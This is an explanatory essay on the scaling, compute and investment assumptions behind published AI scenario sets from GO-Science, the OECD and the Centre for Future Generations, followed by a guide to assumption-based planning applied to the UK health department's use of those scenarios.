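# Scaling and compute assumptions in AI scenarios

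## What scenarios assume about AI technology and compute

A scenario set is a group of contrasting accounts of the future that an organisation uses to test its plans. Scenario sets about artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe work, security, regulation and relations between states. Each scenario also rests on assumptions about how developers will build AI, how much computing power they will have and who will pay for it. Writers often leave these assumptions unstated, even though they limit what else can happen. A scenario in which machines replace most office staff by 2030, for instance, requires both capable machines and enough chips to run them.

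### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives one expected course of events, perhaps with a high and a low variant. Most forecasting models extend past trends into the future. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the United Kingdom's Government Office for Science, argues that such models assume the system works in a fixed way and become less reliable once the system changes.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, gave the classic statement of this problem. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate, which leads managers to trust them, and then they fail at the major turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

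A scenario set leaves open which future will happen. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set as a few contrasting, plausible futures that managers use to test and refine a strategy. In AI policy, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five accounts of the year 2030. GO-Science assigns them no probabilities and expects the real future to mix elements of several. A department can ask how a draft policy would fare in each of the five.

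Three terms recur in scenario planning. A critical uncertainty is a factor that strongly affects the outcome and whose course nobody knows. An axis is a factor that varies between two or more outcomes across a set of scenarios. AI adoption, for example, might range from regular use under tight limits to use throughout the economy. A predetermined element is a development so far under way that every scenario in the set should include it. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen also knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later. He found that Shell's managers could not act on scenarios that only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and he came to see finding predetermined elements as fundamental to planning. For people writing about AI, it is hard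 to decide whether growth in computing power is a predetermined element.

### From money to capability and back

Most AI scenarios assume the same chain of causes. Developers and their backers spend on chips, electric power and buildings. These provide compute, meaning computing work or the capacity for it. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Compute and better methods produce more capable models, customers pay to use them, and the revenue helps fund more chips. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, bases its AI scenarios on a version of this chain in which hardware, algorithms, investment and new training methods reinforce one another.

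Developers use training compute to produce a model and inference compute to run the finished model. Answering one request, such as checking a rental contract, can occupy some chips for a few seconds, or for many minutes if the model reasons at length first. Companies can often use the same chips for training and inference, and a world without new training runs could still need a great deal of compute to run existing models.

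A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and its size, data and training compute. Each doubling of one of these inputs removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. The pattern is useful for planning, but it isn't guaranteed to continue, and CFG notes that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature. The error is also a technical measure, typically of how badly a language model predicts text, so a scaling law doesn't show how much a given fall in error is worth to an employer.

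Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute, as when a delivery driver finds a shorter round and drops off the same parcels on less fuel. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, sets out the usual way to combine it with hardware:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

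A developer whose training methods become ten times as efficient can train as if it had ten times as many chips. Ho suspects that calling these gains "algorithmic" is misleading, because much of the improvement seems to come from better data rather than new algorithms.

The last term is paradigm, which means the dominant way of building frontier AI, the most capable current systems. Developers now train large language models first on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. The petrol engine was long the equivalent paradigm for cars. Engineers improved it year after year, but the electric motor did not come from those improvements. Under this definition, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, belong to the current AI paradigm, though one could draw the line elsewhere.

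### Where the chain can break

Developers with enough money may still be unable to get the compute they want. In Open Frontier, one of five scenarios from GO-Science, AI progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of compute, not because the method fails. Even without a conflict, buyers in November 2026 wanted more AI chips than manufacturers could supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

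More compute can also fail to produce more capable models if suitable data run short or the models' architecture reaches a limit. Conversely, capabilities can improve without much growth in training compute, as Ho observed in February 2026 about the previous year. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, of a smaller model. A forecast based only on training compute would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5 would be weaker.

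Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, although the formula above may imply that the two are separate inputs. Ho cites experiments in which the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so part of the benefit appears only when developers train at larger scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, likewise reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings rest partly on small experiments, and those behind the Transformer comparison stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which the researchers extended their results. Still, a scenario in which chip supply stops and algorithms keep improving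 at their old rate needs an argument for that assumption.

Companies may also fail to earn revenue from the AI capabilities they paid to develop. In Open Frontier, businesses find that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suffice for most purposes, and the valuations of the leading developers fall. Falling prices can either raise or lower revenue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress in inference by taking the decline in the price of using open-weight models and dividing out the decline in hardware prices. Such progress lets more people use AI on the same chips, but whether sellers earn more depends on how much extra use the lower price attracts.

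Investors supply much of the money before the revenue exists. CFG reported that OpenAI still had negative cash flow despite taking in several billion euros in 2024, and that some analysts expected this to last until 2029. A developer in that position depends on investors' expectations about later years and on the wider economy, so its funding could stop while its models were still improving.

Capable models can also help with AI research, which creates a shorter loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits it into stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than before. The second remains in doubt because researchers need compute for their experiments, and a shortage could still hold them back. The loop does not depend on sales to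 customers, so progress might continue for a while after revenue disappointed, though it would still require chips.

### Two questions, nine combinations

The possible failures in a scenario depend on whether the present method keeps working, stalls or gives way to another, and on whether companies sustain, slow or largely abandon the buildout of chips, power and data centres. In a stall, more compute no longer adds much capability. A slowing buildout still adds capacity, but at a clearly lower rate of growth than in recent years. In a collapse, spending falls sharply and companies cancel projects. Chips already installed remain after a collapse, and can still run models as long as someone pays for the electricity.

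| | Sustained buildout | Slowing buildout | Collapsing buildout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The method continues** | Capability rises at about the recent pace or faster | Models still improve with scale, but the larger ones arrive later | Larger models would be better, yet nobody will finance them |
| **The method stalls** | Ever larger data centres serve more users with models of nearly constant ability | Developers compete on price and on fitting existing models into products | Disappointed investors leave, and cheap spare capacity runs the models that exist |
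| **Another method replaces it** | Developers can try the new method at once on a huge stock of chips | The pace depends on how much compute the new method needs | A small team or a state reaches the frontier cheaply after the large companies have cut back |

The nine cells are not equally likely. A stall would weaken the case for investment, which makes the middle cell of the right-hand column more plausible than a decade-long buildout without better models. But a credit crisis unrelated to AI could end the spending, and investment could continue for years after a stall while businesses learned to use the technology. A collapse in spending would also leave the first question unanswered, because nobody would train the larger model that could show whether the scaling law still held.

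GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario includes both a fall in the AI market in 2028 and a technical slowdown after 2028. A reader who wants to know how a policy would fare under only one of these has to separate them first. This is a reason to treat technical progress and the AI market as separate questions, even when a scenario combines them.

### The position in December 2026

Recent evidence places the world in the top left cell. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months.

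Capability is rising quickly as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks it by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people do the tasks first, and METR then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time those people needed. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs unattended. Using METR's data, GO-Science reports that the horizon for software engineering tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported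 on METR's evaluations of public models in November and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

AI is already speeding up its own development by contributing to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the range around that estimate at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says most of the acceleration is probably due to AI's own part in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders know less about how the speed-up happened than about how large it was.

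Progress is less even on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because they concern extrapolations. But a scenario writer who takes a 12-hour horizon to mean 12 hours of an employee's ordinary work will probably overstate how much AI capability raises revenue and speeds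 up research.

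## What published scenario sets assume about scaling and compute

The UK government's science office has published two sets of AI scenarios, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Centre for Future Generations have published one each. All four sets look to about 2030 and depend on whether models keep improving with scale and whether developers keep getting more chips. Some sets are more explicit about this than others, and in one set the scenarios contradict a premise that the opening chapters treat as nearly certain.

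### How the sets are built

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the earlier of the two British sets. The office wrote it quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. Its staff grouped 27 uncertain factors into five axes: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; and geopolitics. Each axis had two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The staff compared the outcomes in pairs and dropped every combination that contained an implausible pair. Experts then voted on which five of the remaining 13 to develop. The five range from AI Disappoints, in which investors lose interest, to Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which a large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks.

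The second British set, from June 2026, uses the same method with six axes. GO-Science sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Slow Burn and Open Frontier score 1 out of 5 for capability, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy score 3, and Take-Off scores 5.

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ only in the pace of progress: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They rate AI in each scenario on nine scales of ability, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four.

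The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* combines two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. It has five main scenarios with two endings each, and it lists each scenario's baseline assumptions before the story.

| | Government Office for Science, written 2023 | GO-Science, June 2026 | Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | Centre for Future Generations |
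|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does scaling keep producing better models?** | Near certain at the front, more doubtful in the stories | Varied, but even the lowest outcome is well above 2026 | Varied, from a halt to an acceleration | Varied: a ceiling in Plateau, continued gains in Big AI and Diplomacy |
| **Does the compute buildout continue?** | Limits dismissed at the front, then used as turning points | Stated in an annex for the high-adoption scenarios | One of several possible causes in each scenario | Stated: funding dries up in Plateau, compute drives progress in Big AI |
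| **Can a new method arrive before the end date?** | Yes, in two of the five | No, only in the outlook to 2040 | Yes, but counted with other innovations | Yes, in some endings |

### Whether scaling keeps paying off

The Government Office for Science listed several "drivers of change with more certainty" and told readers to assume them in the background of all five scenarios. The first is that frontier models will become more capable. The office reasoned that larger models had generally been better, and that industry experts expected the next generation to use about ten times as much compute. It acknowledged some experts' warnings that compute or data might run short, or that the scaling laws might end, but judged that this was not an immediate concern.

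This claim is modest. It covers only "the next few years" and predicts only some improvement, so it holds even in AI Disappoints. But the scenarios run to 2030, seven years after the office wrote them, and a reasonable expectation about the next generation of models is weak evidence about the third or fourth. The office is less confident in its evidence chapter, where it cites estimates that high-quality text could run out as early as 2026 and describes the medium-term course of investment as uncertain, after a 30% fall between 2021 and 2022. Read alone, the list of drivers makes the premise seem firmer than the evidence supports.

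In its 2026 set, GO-Science leaves open whether compute, data or algorithms will constrain progress, and varies the answer between scenarios along a capability axis. Even the lowest score on that axis, 1, means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026. By 2030, systems at that score write nearly all code and finish some digital tasks that would take an experienced person days. The set therefore has no scenario in which models stay about as good as they were in mid-2026.

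In the OECD paper's Progress Stalls scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues quantify this by letting the time horizons measured in 2025 double once more and then holding them flat. For software engineering, this gives tasks of 4 hours at a 50% success rate, which models had already surpassed when the paper appeared. For Progress Slows, they let the doublings continue but make each take 30% longer, which gives tasks of 2 days. Progress therefore halts in the lowest OECD scenario, while it only slows in the lowest British one. A planner who treats the two as equivalent will test a policy against AI systems with quite different capabilities.

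In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, scaling reaches a ceiling because developers use up the good text on the internet. Extra compute then brings sharply diminishing returns, and synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, is costly and ineffective. In its Big AI scenario, access to compute mainly determines how capable a developer's models are. In Diplomacy, scaling continues and models help to train their successors.

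Plateau also includes a test of its own premise. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending the gains are modest, the scaling laws appear to have reached a ceiling and AI shares fall sharply. In the other ending the new model works reliably over longer tasks, and an open-weight rival matches it four months later. Only the first ending stays a plateau, so a planner who wants a slowdown case has to specify that ending. The test is still useful because it is a specific, dated event that would settle whether progress has plateaued.

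### Whether the buildout continues

The Government Office for Science's scenarios rely on limits to compute, which its report dismisses at the start. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, and only the big laboratories can afford what is left. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a worldwide shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrower systems that need less compute, although chip supply has largely caught up with demand by 2030. AI Disappoints has an "AI bust", in which investors pull out after delays to several prominent systems and later turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. These events affect how the scenarios unfold. The chip shortage, for instance, leads open-source researchers to concentrate on cheaper systems, which lead to the scenario's main breakthrough.

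The access axis in the 2023 set has a related fault. It combines who owns AI with how many chips the world produces, and these need not move together. At the controlled end, large technology companies own most AI, models need a lot of compute and chips are scarce. At the open end, there are many small developers, models need less compute and chips are plentiful. Yet Unpredictable Advanced AI, which has the maximum score for open access, begins with a chip shortage.

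The 2026 set has the most explicit compute assumptions of the four, in section 1.9 of an annex. For scenarios with "higher levels of adoption and displacement", meaning wide use of AI and many lost jobs, GO-Science assumes that investment in compute infrastructure accelerates worldwide and that the total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing exponentially. It also assumes that developers keep making exponential gains in pre-training efficiency, so the first stage of training needs less and less compute for the same result. Both terms of the effective-compute formula therefore keep rising. GO-Science calls these conditions highly uncertain and recommends further modelling.

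GO-Science does not say which scenarios this statement applies to. Transformation Economy and Take-Off clearly qualify, but Augmented Growth scores 4 for adoption and only 2 for displacement, so it is unclear whether the statement covers it. GO-Science also gives no growth rate, and "exponential" covers a very wide range. Over the four years to 2030, a stock of chips grows about 40-fold if it doubles every nine months, but only about 2.5-fold if it doubles every three years. The faster rate could allow far more office work to be automated.

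Compute shortages also appear in the faster scenarios. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outruns the electricity grid and the supply of data centres, and organisations have to choose where to use it. This is consistent with the annex, since demand can grow faster than an exponentially growing supply. In Slow Burn, compute limits slow progress at the frontier, but adoption is limited by the reluctance of businesses and the public to use AI more widely. "Compute constraints" therefore means too little compute to run models in Augmented Growth and too little to develop them in Slow Burn. Faster grid connections for British data centres, for example, would relieve the first shortage but might do little about the second.

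Investment tracks the capability score closely. Both slow scenarios include a market correction in 2028, and none of the three faster ones does. The set therefore has no scenario in which AI progresses quickly through a financial crash, or in which progress slows while investment holds up. A finance ministry might want to examine either case.

Hobbs and colleagues name more causes than the other writers, but they list them together under each scenario. Progress Stalls could happen because larger models and more reasoning training stop helping, because developers cannot obtain more compute or data, because investment drops, or because of public caution or government policy. These causes lead to the same capability scores but belong in different cells of the nine-cell grid above, with very different numbers of data centres. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that a technical stall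 could coincide with high investment, but they don't develop this into a separate case.

The scenario set also includes eight variants of its scenarios, including one in which AI agents improve although progress has otherwise stalled and one in which AI remains poor at social interaction. All eight change what AI can do, and none isolates a single cause. They are useful to planners concerned with skills but less useful to those concerned with power stations, because the figures for Progress Stalls and Progress Slows are task lengths, with no corresponding amounts of compute.

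In Plateau, the Centre for Future Generations also makes two failures coincide, a shortage of data and a loss of funding, but it is more careful about timing. By mid-2026 the largest public models in the scenario have been trained with well over 10²⁷ FLOP, even though the economy is already weakening, because investors paid for the data centres before the downturn. This delay matters for anyone writing a branch about investment, since a fall in funding may not reduce the supply of compute until some years later.

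In Big AI, compute sets the pace of AI development and helps keep the market in the hands of a few American companies. The United States controls critical parts of the chip supply chain, training a frontier model costs billions, and in one ending the largest training runs are set to exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. If someone found a way to train an equally good model with a hundredth of the compute, the scenario would lose one of the main reasons for its concentrated market, though the companies would still control cloud services and access to customers.

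### Whether a new method can arrive in time

Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set depend on a new architecture, with opposite effects on compute use. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into agents that plan and act on their own. This method needs less compute than the big laboratories' models, and the laboratories take some weeks to catch up. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, an architectural breakthrough in 2025 removes the fear that scaling laws have reached their limit, and companies then build the most compute-intensive models yet. A new method can therefore make large data centres less important or give developers a new reason to build them, so a scenario that mentions only "a breakthrough" doesn't establish how it affects demand for chips.

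No scenario in the 2026 set relies on a new architecture for progress before 2030. Where progress continues or accelerates, GO-Science attributes it to scaling existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a sequence of steps. In Take-Off, AI systems that automate AI research also contribute. In Slow Burn, the limits of current architectures contribute to the slowdown, but GO-Science mentions new ones only in the outlook to 2040, when developers look for designs that rely less on scaling laws. In its evidence annex, GO-Science treats the need for a new paradigm as a reason AGI might arrive well after 2030, but it includes no scenario in which one is found early.

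The later British set therefore states its compute premise more clearly than the earlier one but allows less variety in technology. There is a case for this choice, since developers had improved existing methods very quickly between 2023 and 2026, and four years is a short time for a new architecture to be invented and to spread. But the omission leaves some policies untested. In one ending of Big AI, for example, the US government in effect bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a rule works only as long as dangerous capability requires that much compute, and officials have little reason to question that assumption if every advanced model in the set comes from scaling existing architectures.

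Hobbs and colleagues allow for new methods but do not separate them from other improvements. Progress Stalls requires that nobody produces an innovation comparable to the Transformer. Progress Continues can come from larger training runs or from algorithmic innovations as important as those of the past decade. In their arguments against Progress Slows, they write that, given past rates, it may be reasonable to expect further innovations as important as the Transformer within five years. That claim is substantial enough to have supported a scenario of its own. Instead, Progress Continues covers both a world that progresses through ever larger data centres and one that progresses through a cheap new architecture.

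The Centre for Future Generations includes new methods in the endings of its scenarios. In Plateau, FrontierAI's large training run combines more compute with a hybrid of next-word prediction and reinforcement learning, so even a success would not show whether the compute or the new method was responsible. In one ending of Diplomacy, frontier systems move to designs that no longer write out their reasoning in ordinary language. Their performance and memory improve greatly, but researchers lose one way to inspect them. A change of method can therefore affect safety even when the supply of chips stays the same.

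### Why premises go unstated

None of the publishers explains why it put one premise at the front and another in an annex, so the reasons have to be inferred from what is known about how they worked. One reason is probably that the experts agreed on some premises. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, universities and government, and a view that most participants share tends to be listed among the certainties, whether or not it is well founded. The OECD's experts, consulted later, had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress to 2030, and that rate became the main variable in the OECD's scenarios.

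Both British sets are also shaped by their intended users, government departments that mostly want to know about jobs, public services and security. They leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. This is sensible, but some limits on compute result from policy. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints hold back British data centres, and the country buys cloud computing from the rest of Europe instead. An official could easily read that as a fact about technology, although it depends partly on government policy.

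A near end date also makes it easier to treat compute as fixed. Companies have already ordered or begun building some of the data centres that will operate in 2030, so a writer in 2026 can reasonably take those as given. The case for doing this was weaker for the 2023 set, which had to cover seven years.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, comes with a separate compute forecast, so readers can dispute the number of chips it assumes without rejecting the story.

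### What a set can reasonably leave out

The best defence of the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) is that no scenario set can vary everything. With only two outcomes each, the 27 factors behind the 2023 set would give 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. Even a small addition adds a lot of work. If GO-Science had kept its five axes and added the two questions from the nine-cell grid above, each with three outcomes, the number of combinations would have risen from 32 to 288, and the number of pairs to compare in the consistency check from 40 to 109. GO-Science also argued that narratives describing every level of capability and use would no longer be useful to policymakers. It expects departments to write more specific versions, as the UK health department did when it held high capability fixed and varied the rest.

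This is a good reason to hold compute fixed, but not to leave the premise vague, because a fixed premise can be stated in a sentence or two without adding an axis. GO-Science could have named the scenarios that rest on its annex and given a doubling time for the stock of chips, which readers could then have compared with quarterly chip sales. The defence also does not cover the 2023 set, which did vary compute in its stories.

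## How to bring unstated technical assumptions to light

Scenario writers can decide whether to fix or vary a premise only once they know it is there. Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the premises a plan depends on and preparing for their failure. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army. Army planners had been extending trends into a single most likely future, and had planned around the Soviet bloc for some forty years. The bloc's collapse left even their short-range plans in doubt. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name reports on its later use by companies, universities and a large water district.

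### The five steps

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as any claim about the future on which a plan rests, whether or not anyone doubts it. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because a claim such as "Russia is the main military threat" looks like a fact to some people and a judgement to others.

Planners then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and not every important assumption meets that test. The Army spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its concept for future wars would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. That concept would have been in serious trouble if American long-range weapons had proved ineffective. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could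 make it fail before the planning horizon, the last date the plan covers. A premise about chip supply can therefore be safe in a plan that runs to 2028 but vulnerable in one that runs to 2035.

For each of these assumptions, planners set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable the assumption is. Making signposts clear is the hard part. In one Army scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven UN interventions in a row would not settle whether this had happened. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand how much evidence will be enough.

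The last two steps produce shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone who has planned a dinner date but owns an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car if their own breaks down is a hedging action. Hedging takes more work, because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. The 1993 report strongly recommends writing a short scenario for this purpose, with enough detail to make the failure vivid. A branch of an AI scenario set can serve the same purpose.

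To decide whether an action can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there will be and how long the action takes. Planners can wait if the warning will come early enough, or if they could still act quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise, they should consider acting now.

Assumptions can also fail together. Five vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, so Dewar and colleagues advise planning for each failure alone and adding a combination only when its joint effect clearly matters. AI scenarios will often need to include combinations, because a technical stall could drive investors away.

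### Finding what nobody wrote down

The assumptions a plan states openly are often the least useful. In the Army project, Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of them, and the team had to infer the other 8. Of the nine examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing.

Statements that commit to a choice are a good place to start looking for unstated assumptions. Dewar and colleagues found that a statement such as "We will stress offensive operations" revealed more than a promise to produce excellent soldiers, since no army would plan to produce bad ones. In an AI scenario, "hospitals replace most of their booking clerks by 2030" is likewise easier to question than "AI transforms public services." It assumes that models can handle confused or angry callers reliably, that cloud companies have the chips to run them all day, and that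 the service costs less than the clerks did, even if the scenario mentions none of these conditions.

Another technique is to negate a premise and reread the story. In Transformation Economy, one of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, AI displaces a large share of office workers and the profits flow mostly overseas. If running a model cost as much as employing a person, firms would have little reason to automate, most of the workers would keep their jobs, and the overseas profits would shrink, even though the models were just as capable. The story therefore depends on models being cheap to run, a premise GO-Science lists in an annex. The story would stay largely the same if no single company made most AI chips.

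Words such as "continues", "remains", "still" and "increasingly" also signal unstated premises. GO-Science introduces two of its scenarios with the phrase "AI progress continues", in which "continues" covers separate premises about scaling, algorithms and scaffolding. GO-Science also suggests testing policies against the possibility that things "we expect to continue" do not. Its example is the big technology companies staying at or near the frontier, but a reader can apply the same test to chip supply.

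Gaps in a document can also point to its assumptions. Dewar and colleagues argued that the Army was relying on its long-range weapons by showing where the concept depended on them and that it never discussed what to do if they failed. An AI scenario in which every hospital uses the same model, with no mention of outages or price rises, probably assumes a steady and affordable supply of compute.

The Army project's team also asked experts to imagine they had slept for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army's job had become. Their questions indicated which changes mattered most to them. The exercise suits AI scenarios well. A scenario team could ask outsiders to imagine waking in 2030. If several of them ask whether companies still train ever larger models, the scenario's assumption about that belongs on the list.

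Intelligence analysts use a similar tool, the key assumptions check. The CIA's manual, *A Tradecraft Primer*, divides it into four steps: review the current line of analysis, spell out its premises, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The check is quick and works best at the start of a project, so it suits a team still drafting its scenarios. It produces a short list of premises but no signposts or hedges. Assumption-based planning takes longer and starts from a finished plan.

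### The health department's baseline

The UK Department of Health and Social Care adapted the GO-Science scenarios for its own planning. It treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept three scenarios that contain it: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department then extended each further into the future and tested it in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector.

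The department reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the strategic question for health and care was how the UK would deploy, govern and gain from it. This is sensible, because the department has little influence over how fast frontier models improve, and the scenarios with the most capable AI are likely to put the most strain on staffing and oversight. Even the scenarios it dropped assume some further progress. This is a good reason not to make capability the main question, but some of the department's policies could still fail if AI proved less capable than assumed.

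"High capability" covers several premises that could fail separately. The table rates five of them for the period to 2030. The ratings are judgements based largely on the evidence GO-Science published, not the department's own ratings.

| Premise | Load | Vulnerability | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General capability keeps rising, to about the level of a remote worker** | High for plans that hand over whole jobs, low for plans that use existing tools | Low to moderate | Two new generations of models bring no gain on the department's own test tasks | Keep a version of each policy that works with today's models |
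| **Gains on checkable tasks carry over to clinical and care work** | High | High | New models score better on exams but no better in hospital trials | Keep training staff at the planned rate until trials succeed |
| **Cloud companies can supply enough compute to run the models** | High | Moderate | Suppliers ration use or turn down new contracts | Rank services by priority and prepare smaller models for the essential ones |
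| **Investors keep paying for new models and data centres** | Moderate | Moderate | A supplier ends support for a model early | Secure the right to keep running the model and to move data elsewhere |
| **AI does the work for much less than staff cost** | High | Moderate | Cost per case, including checks by staff, shows no saving for two years | Put break clauses in contracts and delay job cuts |

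Some policies depend on the first premise more than others. The King's Fund's *Implementation and scaling of AI in health and social care* notes that most AI tools being developed or trialled in health care are not at the technical frontier. A plan to spread those tools to more hospitals would survive a slowdown in frontier AI, but a plan to train fewer radiologists because future models will supposedly read most scans unaided might not survive one.

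The second premise is the most vulnerable because much of health and care work is hard for a computer to check. GO-Science warns in its annex that gains in mathematics and coding may not transfer easily to such work, and that a shortage of specialised data, particularly in health care, could increasingly limit models. A model can improve at diagnosis questions with known answers and still be poor at deciding whether a frail patient can safely go home.

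The department already varies the health system's own infrastructure, so the third premise concerns the capacity that outside companies can sell. GO-Science concedes that the compute and energy needed for widespread use could become a significant constraint in many futures. It is less worried about investment, and argues that a downturn might slow development without removing AI's potential to transform the economy. The fourth premise therefore matters only moderately, since hospitals could keep using existing models. GO-Science reports that the price of each token, the small unit of text that a model processes, is falling, but that reasoning models use more compute when they respond. The cost of a completed case may therefore fall much more slowly than the price of a token.

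The department can do little to shape the first and fourth premises, which depend mostly on foreign developers and investors. It has more influence over the second. It could give developers access to well-documented health data, with safeguards for patients, and pay for trials on ordinary wards. It could also reserve computing capacity under long contracts to protect its supply.

How long a hedge takes to put in place determines whether it has to start now. Training a consultant radiologist takes more than a decade, so if the department cut training places in 2027 and hospital trials had disappointing results in 2029, it could not make up the shortage for years. It should therefore keep the places from the start. Moving a booking service to a smaller model might take only a few months, so the department could prepare the switch and wait for a signpost before making it.

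Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier removed other possibilities besides slow technical progress. Slow Burn is the set's low-adoption scenario, in which public opposition deters some organisations from using AI in health care. Adoption is extensive in all three scenarios that the department kept, although the department still lists adoption as an uncertainty. GO-Science warns that high capability could coexist with low adoption. Open Frontier has the highest score for distribution, with American, European and Chinese suppliers competing at affordable prices. A department that wants to know whether the UK should build or buy its AI has good reason to study a future in which buying is easy. The department may have restored some of this variety when it extended the scenarios, but keeping one of the two as a check would have been safer.

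### Where the method goes wrong

The list of assumptions can become too long to use. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit but thought 2,000 was clearly too many. They suggest ranking assumptions by risk, roughly importance multiplied by probability of failing, and cutting from the bottom. They also advise cutting as late as possible, because some of the assumptions that look safest later fail. For example, planners would once have been tempted to cut the assumption that the Soviet threat in Europe would persist, because its failure seemed too unlikely. Dewar and colleagues also concluded from business experience that more than six alternative worlds become unwieldy, so a scenario team should expect to write full branches for only a few of the failures it finds.

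Signposts are useful only if someone watches them, so Dewar and colleagues want planners to say who will monitor each one and to make sure the monitoring is feasible. The best observer often works elsewhere. The Army's doctrine writers, for example, depend on intelligence staff for news of foreign technology. The health department could follow hospital trials itself but would probably need another part of government to watch the finances of AI suppliers.

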